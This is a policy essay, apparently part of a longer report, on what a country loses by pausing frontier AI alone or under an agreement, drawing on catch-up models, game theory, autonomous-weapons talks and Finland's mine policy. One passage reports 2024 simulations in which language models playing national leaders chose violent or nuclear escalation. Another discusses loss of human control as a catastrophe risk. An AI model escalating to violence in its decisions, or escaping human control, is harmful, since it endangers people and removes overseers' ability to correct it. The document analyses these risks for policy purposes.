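No government has halted its own frontier AI development (work on the most capable general-purpose systems) while a rival carried on, so estimates of the loss have to come from modeling. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how long a follower would need to catch a leader that had stopped. The calculation is roughly the one York made for the hydrogen bomb, except that Gan's follower learns from the leader while catching up.

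### How a follower catches a halted leader

Gan measures AI capability on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can do the engineering work of AI research by itself. At 1, it surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months, slowly at first and then much faster, because better AI speeds up research. The follower starts at −0.0585, where the leader stood six months earlier. With Gan's numbers, its progress per month is

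a × 2^(t/12) × 10^B + d × (A − B)

A is the leader's capability, B is the follower's, and t is the number of months since the start. The first term is the follower's own research. Its basic speed, a, is 0.0016. The factor 2^(t/12) doubles that speed every year as the country adds chips, and 10^B makes research ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at 0. The second term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader's work. It closes a fraction d of the gap each month, and Gan sets d at 0.106. Diffusion stops if the follower moves ahead.

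At the start, diffusion adds 0.0062 a month and the follower's own research 0.0014, so diffusion supplies 81 per cent of its progress. At that pace the follower would close the gap in about 7.7 months. But diffusion shrinks along with the gap, and the follower's own research grows too slowly to make up for it. Working through the equation with the leader halted at 0 gives these values:

| Months since the leader stopped | Remaining gap | Own research per month | Diffusion per month | Total per month |
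|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.058 | 0.0014 | 0.0062 | 0.0076 |
| 3 | 0.038 | 0.0018 | 0.0041 | 0.0058 |
| 6 | 0.023 | 0.0022 | 0.0024 | 0.0046 |
| 9 | 0.010 | 0.0027 | 0.0011 | 0.0038 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.0032 | 0 | 0.0032 |

The follower draws level after 12 months, by which time it is moving less than half as fast as when it began.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose a and d to reproduce them. The model shows that a six-month lag takes 12 months to close only if the follower gets most of its progress from the leader. In a simpler version with constant speeds, the follower would have to get 94 per cent of its progress from diffusion if the lead were four months, and 58 per cent if it were eight.

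Gan's follower is also very weak on its own. It does research at the speed that 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute (chips, data centres and electricity) would allow. If it had as much compute as the leader but learned nothing from the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months. That is less than the six-month lag because the leader had fewer chips when it made the same progress.

The leader can slow down a great deal without losing its place when its rival is this weak. At full speed it uses half its compute to make AI more capable. It can cut that share to about 0.86 per cent and stay ahead indefinitely, but at 0.5 per cent the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. A leader close to the 0.86 per cent limit has almost no time to respond if something goes wrong.

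### What happens after the follower passes

A leader that pauses can be overtaken and still finish first. Suppose the leader pauses for three years while the follower continues. The follower passes it after 12 months, no longer benefits from the diffusion of the leader's advances, and is only about a fifth of the way up the scale when the leader restarts. The leader's compute has doubled every six months during the pause, so it has 64 times as much as before. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the leader's research is now eight times as fast. The leader reaches the top of the scale in less than four months, ahead of the follower.

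On these assumptions, a long pause would leave the country behind for a little over two years. The damage would depend on what the rival could do in that time, for instance with new weapons or cyberattacks. It would be severe if a temporary lead let the rival disarm the country, and perhaps slight if the rival gained only better software.

The calculation also assumes that the paused country keeps buying chips at the old rate. It would need those chips to resume training quickly, but companies might not keep paying for them if the law stopped them from training better models. They could still use the chips to serve customers, but Gan accepts that a slowdown may change the incentive to invest. With less compute at the restart, the country would need longer to recover its lead.

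### Why slowing down alone can raise the danger

The main reason to pause is to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, which Gan defines as a catastrophic failure of AI or a loss of human control over it. He assumes a 75 per cent chance of one if a single country develops AI at full speed. This figure also comes from the AI Futures Project, and he treats it as the top of a range. The chance rises to 80 per cent if two countries race.

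If the leader stops for 12 months at the bottom of the scale and moves its effort into safety research, the risk falls to 29 per cent, because what it learns in that year makes every later stage safer. If it spends a year's pause using all its compute to serve customers, the risk is still 71 per cent and the follower overtakes it.

Some slowdowns raise the global risk if a rival keeps racing. One is a ceiling on monthly risk, which forces the leader to go slower whenever its AI becomes too dangerous. It would cut the risk from 75 to 65 per cent if the leader had no rival, but with a rival racing it raises the global risk from 80 to 97 per cent. Another is a rule that researchers may use only AI models that are some months old. It would cut the risk from 75 to 68 per cent without a rival, but raises the global risk from 80 to 87 per cent with one.

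The reason is that both rules slow the leader mostly near the top of the capability scale, where each month is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, but it learns about safety only half as fast as the leader. Two countries then have extremely capable AI, one of them with poor safeguards. Under the risk ceiling, the chance of a catastrophe that starts with the follower rises from 13 to 47 per cent.

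The results for a lone pause depend heavily on how the race ends. For the main figures, Gan assumes that the first country to finish can end the danger from both programmes, perhaps by intervening against the other. If the follower instead carries on to the top of the scale, a 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent, because it makes the leader's own AI safer but does little about the other country's. A government that cannot stop its rival's programme would therefore get little protection from pausing alone, unless the rival also adopted its safety methods.

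### Why a joint pause becomes harder to sustain

Gan models a joint pause as a prisoner's dilemma with illustrative payoffs. Each country gets 3.2 if it advances alone, 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it pauses alone. Compared with a race, a country therefore loses 0.4 by pausing alone and gains 1.5 if both pause.

Each country is tempted to cheat because a secret programme that succeeds brings it an extra 0.7. If inspectors find the programme in time, the other country restarts and the cheating country loses 1.5. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32 per cent. At that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

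Inspectors would have to detect a secret programme in the trailing country before it caught up with the paused leader. A programme that began at the start of the pause would take 12 months to catch up. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a programme that began later would run faster. It would take 8.6 months if it began after one year and 5.7 months if it began after two, even though neither country's AI had improved during the pause.

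The countries have to pay for more intensive inspection to keep the same chance of discovery in a shorter time. By 18.9 months into the pause, the follower's catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months, and inspection costs each country 1.5, which is everything it gains from the pause. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for inspection.

This date is sensitive to the inputs. Halving the cost of inspection extends it to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. The date falls to 10.9 months if a country needs two months to restart its programme, and rises to 25.5 months if the agreement also commits the follower to as much safety research as the leader. A follower with as much compute as the leader could not sustain an agreement at the original cost of inspection. None of these variations would support the five-year joint American and Chinese pause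 that the AI Futures Project has proposed.

Gan's payoffs also assume a 40 per cent risk of catastrophe if both countries race, compared with 80 per cent in his simulation. When he uses the higher figure, the leader at first prefers to keep waiting even after it catches the follower cheating, so its threat to restart deters nobody. The threat becomes believable as safety research gradually makes a race survivable, but the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. The figure of 18.9 months is more useful as an illustration of how growing compute weakens an agreement than as a forecast.

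### How far ahead the United States is

Gan writes about a generic leader and follower, but the obvious candidates are the United States and China. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

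Later Chinese releases still lagged behind the leading models. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release, but that it lagged behind the American frontier. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, performed significantly below the newest leading models. Epoch AI estimates a shorter lag, with open-weight models four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026, but this compares types of release and only indirectly compares countries.

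Other measures suggest that the lead has almost gone. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 described the gap as "effectively closed", with the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record.

These findings can all be true, because a small difference in scores may represent many months of work. If the best score on some test rises by 4 per cent a year, a gap of 2.7 per cent equals about eight months of progress. Gan's model uses a lag measured in time, so the estimates from Epoch AI and CAISI are more relevant to it, and his figure of six months fits them reasonably well. But those estimates compare released models, so they understate the lead of a company that keeps its best model to itself.

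Nobody has measured how much China's progress depends on American work. China has $12.4 billion in private AI investment, against $285.9 billion in the United States, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). If compute followed the same ratio, China would have about 4 per cent of the American total, and its own research would run at about a fifth of American speed. That is between the 13 per cent of Gan's follower and the 27 per cent at which a follower needs 9.1 months to close the same six-month gap, so these figures would imply a catch-up time of between nine and 12 months. Private investment is a crude guide to compute, partly because it leaves out Chinese state spending.

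The flow of knowledge may also be slowing. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. In Gan's model, halving diffusion extends the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. A country that paused alone could therefore gain some time by guarding its research.

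All of this evidence comes from a period in which the leader kept advancing. The lag might also be quite different by the time AI can automate its own engineering, the point at which Gan's calculation starts.

### Whether racing would make a country safer

The loss from pausing alone has to be compared with what the country would get by racing, and racing does not guarantee winning. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman examine the case for an American race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly every mental task. The case assumes that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing self-defeating.

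A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. The racing country could escape this danger only if the rival did not understand the stakes, could not see the project, or thought it might win the race itself. If the rival did not understand the stakes, there would be no race. A project of the required scale is unlikely to stay secret. A rival that still hopes to win must be close behind, which leaves no margin for safety. Security good enough to stop spies from stealing the work and erasing the lead would make an attack the rival's best remaining option.

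The second danger is losing control of the AI. A country can gain a decisive advantage only if its AI improves too fast for others to respond. That speed also leaves researchers little time to check whether their methods of control still work, and a race leaves them even less. Even if those methods work, the few people who command the system would have overwhelming power over their own country, so an American victory could destroy the democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

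The argument depends on the assumption that AI would give one country a decisive advantage. If AI increases military power gradually, rivals have less reason to attack, but a country that pauses for a year also has less to fear. Katzke and Futerman add that a country can give up the race to superintelligence and still keep a general lead in technology. Less advanced AI would then replace much of what the country had given up.

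In the assurance game, a country's worst outcome is still to pause alone, so the argument does not show that it should pause regardless of what its rival does. In one example, a rational government races because it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the government abstains, and it regards the two outcomes as equally bad. The argument supports an agreement, which can work with imperfect inspection because neither side much wants to cheat.

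If a race is dangerous enough, pausing alone is better for a country than racing, even if its rival races. Gan's payoffs allow a rough calculation of the threshold. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent when one country advances, the two choices are worth the same when the risk with both advancing is about 53 per cent. Above that, pausing alone is better. Much of the disagreement over pausing alone may therefore be about how much a second racing country adds to the danger, and nobody has a reliable estimate of that.

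Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also count war and loss of control among the dangers, and add that the United States might lose the race. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. An attack becomes more plausible if one country's AI is visibly improving very fast.

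They also doubt that China is racing at all. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they trace most of the talk of a race to American sources. By sprinting to beat China, the United States could push it into racing. If they are right, Gan's assumption that the follower presses on at full speed whatever the leader does may exaggerate the danger of pausing. But Chinese companies would still want to catch up for commercial reasons, so even a rival whose government has no grand ambitions might overtake a paused leader.

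Some advocates of racing, including the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, have argued that a country with a lead can use part of it to work on safety later. Gan's 12-month pause is an example of this, and the fall in risk from 80 to 29 per cent suggests that the idea has some merit. But a lead reduces the risk only if the country that holds it is willing to stop, and Rendall and his colleagues object that the American government has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be safe.

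A country can share its safety research without an agreement and lose little by it. Rendall and colleagues recommend doing so because no government wants a rival to lose control of superintelligence. Gan's figures for a follower that carries on to the end support this recommendation. If the follower adopts half of what the leader learns about safety, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 47 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 94 per cent. In a full-speed race, the same sharing lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent, because the leader has had less time to learn anything useful. The main drawback is that some safety research may also help the rival build more capable AI.

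### Having the power and promising not to use it

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "restraint" for a policy that does not involve a pause. The United States would develop powerful AI, perhaps well before anyone else, and try to convince other countries that it will not "trample" them, meaning use the AI to threaten their survival. This is meant to make a preventive attack on the United States less likely. In the terms of the earlier sum, the country keeps the weapon's value in most uses and tries to lower p, the probability of war.

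Such a promise is hard to believe. A penalty that would deter the United States today might not deter a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. Its leaders may also be replaced, or may change their minds once they could dominate everyone else.

Spending money does not show good faith, because a government that planned to dominate its rivals would gladly spend the same amount. It has even more to gain from being left alone until it is ready. A public promise is somewhat more convincing because breaking it would damage the country's reputation, but a dominant state may not care about its reputation, and American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an enemy.

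Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that the country recovers only by keeping its word. It could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it then attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But the stake would have to be very large, and a country strong enough to overpower its rivals might also be strong enough to take the chips back.

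A stronger approach is to remove the ability to break the promise, such as by building AI that refuses to help with such an attack. Developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably. Other governments would also have to be sure that the United States had no hidden system without the safeguard, and that the AI would not help design an ordinary weapon or a successor system without it.

Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several modest measures for now, including regular diplomacy, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more say over a first strike. But one earlier war powers bill covered only combat that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week, and an AI-enabled strike might be over sooner. New rules for secret AI weapons could also backfire by making people think such weapons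 were close.

Partial reassurance may be enough, because a rival is unlikely to be certain that the worst will happen. Suppose it sees a 30 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that, if so, the United States would gain that advantage, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it to trample others. The overall probability is 6 per cent. Measures that halved the last figure would cut this to 3 per cent, which might be too low to justify risking a nuclear war. The reassurance also has to last only until the rival catches up or finds another way to protect itself.

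A country that restrains itself in this way loses much less than it would by pausing. It gives up one use of AI and keeps the research, the economic benefits and the means of defending itself. But this kind of restraint doesn't protect against losing control of the AI or give researchers more time to prevent that.

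## Which lessons from weapons apply to AI

A government can also restrain its use of AI without pausing the research, by refusing weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision. The experience with gas and mines applies fairly directly to these autonomous weapons, because armies would use them in battle and other weapons could serve many of the same purposes. That experience applies less well to frontier AI, because it has many uses besides war, companies build it mainly for civilian customers, and it improves every few months.

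### Autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

The United States, China and Russia have not given up autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not ban the weapons. China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. Its 2022 definition of unacceptable autonomous weapons was very narrow, covering only those that, among other things, could not be stopped once launched. Few armies would want such a weapon. Russia has long held that existing humanitarian law is enough.

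In November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose protocol on mines still binds Finland, met in Geneva to review the convention. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the convention works by consensus, and Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that its 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate such rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition.

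Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, writes that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun reports that experts will draft the text until 2028 and recommend whether it should be binding.

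The states that want binding rules could write their own treaty, as supporters of the mine ban did in 1997 after this convention had produced only restrictions. The United States and Russia would probably stay outside it. A member bordering Russia would then be restraining itself unilaterally, as Finland did with mines from 2012.

### What a state would lose by refusing autonomous weapons

The military case for autonomous weapons rests on speed and numbers. A person needs seconds to recognise a target and approve an attack, which is too slow against some missiles. Since about 1980, warships have therefore carried guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically. Numbers matter because an army that needs a pilot for every drone can't attack with more drones at once than it has pilots.

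The war in Ukraine supports part of this case. Jamming often cuts the link between pilot and drone shortly before impact. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that software that can finish the flight on its own raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs almost seven drones per hit without the software and 1.3 with it, so an army that refused it would need about five times as many drones to do the same damage.

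In most of these attacks, however, a soldier chooses the target and the software only steers the drone to it. A state could refuse weapons that select their own targets and keep most of the gain. Both armies also fly drones that trail an optical fibre, which jamming does not affect, so the pilot stays in control until impact. The fibre limits the drone's range, but these drones already work in battle, and a state that refused autonomous targeting could use them instead.

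*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) uses the drone war to illustrate competition overriding restraint, because both sides rapidly increased their production and use of drones while diplomats discussed limits on weapons. But no treaty restricted drones, and people flew most of them. The war therefore shows that states under pressure buy permitted weapons that work, but not what a state would lose by keeping a human in charge of targets.

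Whether a shortage of pilots matters depends on the supply of drones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army has 500 crews who can each make two attacks an hour. If it receives 5,000 drones a day, the crews can use them all in five hours. If it receives 50,000, they would need 50 hours to use one day's supply, and an enemy whose drones did not need pilots could attack on a much larger scale. The military disadvantage of refusing autonomy may therefore grow from small to large as drone production rises.

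Autonomy also has dangers for the army that uses it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations from 2024 in which five language models played national leaders and military decision-makers. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation. Tests on twelve later models gave similar results. Those models are now old. Playing a national leader is also a very different task from finding tanks with a drone, so the simulations support keeping AI out of command decisions more strongly than they support refusing autonomous drones.

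A state that refused autonomous weapons could usually reverse the decision quickly, because a drone that needs a human to choose its target may need only new software to operate without one. Finland's army could likewise turn its directional charges into mines once the country had left the mine ban. This reduces the strategic disadvantage of restraint, but it also makes it easy to break a promise secretly. An inspector who examined a drone's airframe and warhead would learn little about whether a human had to approve its attacks. A state that relied on a rival's promise would have to watch how the rival's weapons behaved in war, when it might already be under attack.

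### The same mechanisms with frontier AI

The mechanisms that decided the cost of restraint over weapons also operate with frontier AI, but most of them work differently.

| Mechanism | Weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Added value | Mostly military, and often small for renounced weapons | Military and civilian, so losses begin in peacetime |
| Substitutes | Could stay useful for decades | Older models, which fall further behind each month |
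| Retaliation | Helped to deter the use of gas | Hard to apply to development, which is not an attack |
| Detection | Easy for most nuclear tests, hard for germ laboratories | Feasible for large training runs, very hard for copied models |
| Reversal | Slow once a state had destroyed its stocks | Quick to resume, but possibly too late to start |
| Rivals' responses | Governments stopped when they had their own reasons | Companies must stop too, but followers also learn less |

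#### Value, substitutes and retaliation

The calculation used for weapons, again with invented numbers, gives an expected value of 1 for a weapon worth 20 in a war that has a 5 per cent chance of happening. If the same technology also adds 3 to national income, giving it up loses 4, and three-quarters of that loss is certain. Past restraint is therefore a poor guide to AI, because states mostly renounced weapons they could do without. In this respect frontier AI is more like the submarine than gas. The United States stopped applying legal limits to its submarines within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

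The benefit of restraint also differs for AI. Stored gas killed Allied sailors at Bari, but no government feared that its own gas might destroy the country. Some governments and many researchers do fear losing control of advanced AI. If losing control counted as a loss of 500, and a pause lowered its probability by one percentage point, the expected gain would be 5, more than the whole loss in the example. Whether restraint is a net loss can therefore depend on a danger about which the weapons cases provide little evidence.

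A country that stopped training new models could keep using its old ones. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) builds on a proposed international agreement that would prohibit training above a set amount of compute but allow states to run existing systems. Those systems would be the main substitute for new ones, but they would become outdated quickly, whereas Finland's old mines could have lasted more than fifty years in storage. If the best AI became 5 per cent more useful each month, a model frozen today would be about three-quarters as useful as the best AI after six months and less than a third as useful after two years. A small country can rent newer models from an ally's companies, but the companies or their government could withdraw access in a crisis.

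Retaliation in kind worked against gas because a gas attack was a distinct act that the victim could answer within days. Training a model is not an attack, and a rival can answer it in kind only by training another. Fujimoto and Benz cite a proposed alternative called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance, so the threat would apply to development instead of use. Britain could keep its gas in store and wait to see what Germany did, but a government following this scheme would have to attack first, based on an estimate of what the rival's project would soon become.

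#### What inspectors could see

Fujimoto and Benz give an example of how well inspection can work with physical weapons. Under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors distinguished the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspectors have no comparable test for what an AI system will do. Researchers can partly work out how a model reaches its answers, but not conclusively enough for experts in rival countries to accept the result.

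Chips are easier to inspect than behaviour. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, and that relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips. As a last resort, a state could switch off its chips and let a rival's inspectors confirm that they are off, though it would lose the income from running existing models.

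A trained model is much harder to find than a large training run. It can run on a few chips, and a spy could carry its weights, the numbers that training produces, on a portable drive, since even those of the largest open models take up only about one terabyte. Large training runs are therefore closer to nuclear tests, which other states can usually detect, while copies of a trained model are closer to germ cultures, which are easy to hide.

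Better algorithms could also make training easier to hide. Estimates of how much they reduce the compute needed for a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. In two years, it would take about 11,000 at the low estimate and 28 at the high one. Inspectors would probably miss 28 chips, though they could find 11,000. To prevent this, an agreement would also have to restrict research, and Barnett suggests interviewing researchers regularly. Few people can advance the frontier, so their disappearance into a secret programme might attract attention. Monitoring researchers would achieve much less if AI systems could do the research.

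#### Restraint that comes too late

Finland will probably start producing new mines about three years after deciding to leave the mine ban. A country that paused AI but kept its chips, staff and models might resume in weeks or months, though it would still have to make up lost progress. Stopping may be harder than resuming, and a government that lets development continue might not be able to stop it later.

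Barnett sorts fifteen developments that could take away this option by how easily governments could undo them.

| How easily governments could undo it | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | 4 | Political influence of AI companies, refusal of international inspection |
| Difficult | 6 | Chips spread too widely to track, society's dependence on AI |
| Almost impossible | 5 | Better algorithms, release of a catastrophically dangerous model |

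Even training such a model without releasing it falls into the last group, because a government that deleted its copy could not prove that no other copy remained. South Africa, by contrast, dismantled its few bombs and let inspectors account for the uranium. These ratings are Barnett's own judgements, and Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. The point about copies is still persuasive, because software is easy to duplicate.

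Barnett recommends that governments act early, at relatively small cost, to keep a halt possible, and decide later whether to halt. This advice is useful even to a government that doubts the danger. But one country cannot preserve that option alone, because algorithms will improve and chips will spread elsewhere. Barnett accepts that a state that slows down unilaterally risks falling behind, and concludes that almost any lasting restraint needs international verification.

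#### More rivals, and different ones

Kennedy and Khrushchev could each order a stop to their own country's nuclear tests, but a government that wants to slow AI must first restrain its companies, then persuade other governments to restrain theirs. Dasdan uses a result from Schelling's work to explain why restraint is harder with more developers. Suppose one developer gains 4 by pressing ahead and causes harm of 12, which all developers share equally. With two developers, each bears 6 of the harm, so the developer does better by holding back. With four, each bears only 3, so the developer does better by pressing ahead, even though the total harm exceeds its gain.

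Dasdan's paper, first released in December 2025, also compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions, and rates AI as less favourable for coordination on most of them. A separate "Tragedy Index" grades how severely different problems meet five conditions:

- many independent actors
- choices that harm others
- a gain from defecting whatever the others do
- a better outcome for all if everyone cooperates
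- obstacles to enforcement

AI breakthroughs score worst, ahead of climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs.

The ranking is less solid than the paper's mathematics. Computer-checked proofs show what follows if the payoffs meet the conditions, but not whether real governments have those payoffs. The third condition describes a prisoner's dilemma. If governments fear losing control of AI enough to prefer mutual restraint to winning, they are in an assurance game and the condition fails. Dasdan calls the index heuristic, and the eight-part comparison is also a qualitative judgement. The comparison counts biological weapons control as a success, although the Soviet Union secretly violated the Biological Weapons Convention for most of the treaty's first two decades.

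One difference between AI and weapons favours restraint. A follower in AI may owe most of its progress to the leader's work, as in Gan's model, so a leader that stops development also slows its rival. An American hydrogen bomb test helped Soviet scientists too, but AI companies give rivals far more to learn from by publishing papers and selling access to their models.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

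The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in 2018 that AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a weapon. Countries agreed to limit particular products, such as battleships, but not engines in general, although engines transformed war. On this view, governments should control specific military uses of AI and leave the general technology alone. The argument is convincing for most AI, but it doesn't deal well with systems that might be dangerous before anyone puts them in a weapon. The rules that govern uranium may be a closer parallel for those systems, since they apply long before a state has a bomb and still permit power stations.

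Fujimoto and Benz repeat three differences between nuclear weapons and AI that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison identified in 2023. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons need large physical facilities, while AI is digital. AI also changes so fast that a treaty may be out of date before diplomats finish it. The second difference applies less to training frontier AI, which still takes huge data centres, than to finished models.

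Fujimoto and Benz nonetheless use nuclear arms control as their main guide, because they think it dealt with comparable stakes, has the longest record of agreements between hostile superpowers and is familiar to AI researchers. Familiarity makes an argument easier to follow but is not evidence that it is right. The record also includes New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic warheads, which expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control. For now they see more promise in confidence-building measures, such as telling rivals about military AI research, which reduce suspicion without limiting anything. A state that took such steps alone would lose little apart from some secrecy.

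### Finland's mines and its call to control AI

In October 2026, Finland was leading an effort to control frontier AI while its army prepared to buy a million anti-personnel mines. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, had begun the effort in September. Their joint text in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has three demands. Companies should test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess them. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. United Nations members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

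Twenty-two leaders signed at the launch, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) noted that the United States and China were missing. Støre told The Wall Street Journal that the American president seemed to think only beating China mattered (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026, *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*).

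On 28 October, Stubb and Støre held a virtual meeting with leaders from 29 countries, and a joint statement set out how to follow up the call. On 9 November, Finland and Norway joined France, Canada, the Netherlands and Bahrain in a declaration in Paris, which companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes promises to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive findings, but no promise to slow development.

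Zaghloul (2026), in *Finland's Landmine U-Turn Raises Questions About Its Global AI Control Push*, describes an apparent contradiction between Finland's rearming with a weapon that most countries ban and its urging limits on AI, whose most advanced models are developed in other countries. Stubb had defended the withdrawal from the mine ban by saying that Russia was "an aggressive, imperialist state" that was outside the treaty and used mines ruthlessly, as Kyiv Independent's *Finland votes to withdraw from landmine treaty, citing Russian threat* reports. An American or Chinese leader could use the same argument to reject limits on AI that the other country had not accepted.

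Mines are closer to AI than they first appear, because the International Committee of the Red Cross regards them as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Once a soldier has laid one, nobody decides whom it will kill. Estonia and Latvia, which left the mine ban two weeks before Finland, also signed the call for AI to remain under human control, but it concerns frontier models and does not mention autonomous weapons. Three days after the Paris declaration, Norway and Britain agreed to deepen cooperation on AI, including in defence (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

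The best reply is that Finland is applying what it learned from mines. It gave them up without Russia, judged about twelve years later that this had become too dangerous, and now asks for AI controls that include verification. It has not asked the United States or China to stop alone. The dangers also differ. Russian mines threaten Finland in a war with Russia, and Finnish mines can provide some protection. If a company in California or Beijing lost control of a powerful AI system, Finland could be harmed without being anyone's enemy, and building a powerful system of its own would not protect it. The country that built the system would also be in danger, which gives it a reason to accept limits. Russia never had that reason to accept limits on mines.

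This reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but the signatories do not say what they would do if the United States or China stayed out. The mine ban became one-sided for Finland in the same way. The signatories have also sacrificed very little so far, since none of their countries leads in frontier AI. By Bidgood and Revill's reasoning about costly steps, this gives Washington and Beijing little reason to be impressed. The signatories could make a more convincing offer by refusing to buy or host models that had not passed independent tests. That would deprive their own companies and armies of some of the best AI, but the signatories' countries together are a large market, and an American company might accept inspection to keep it.
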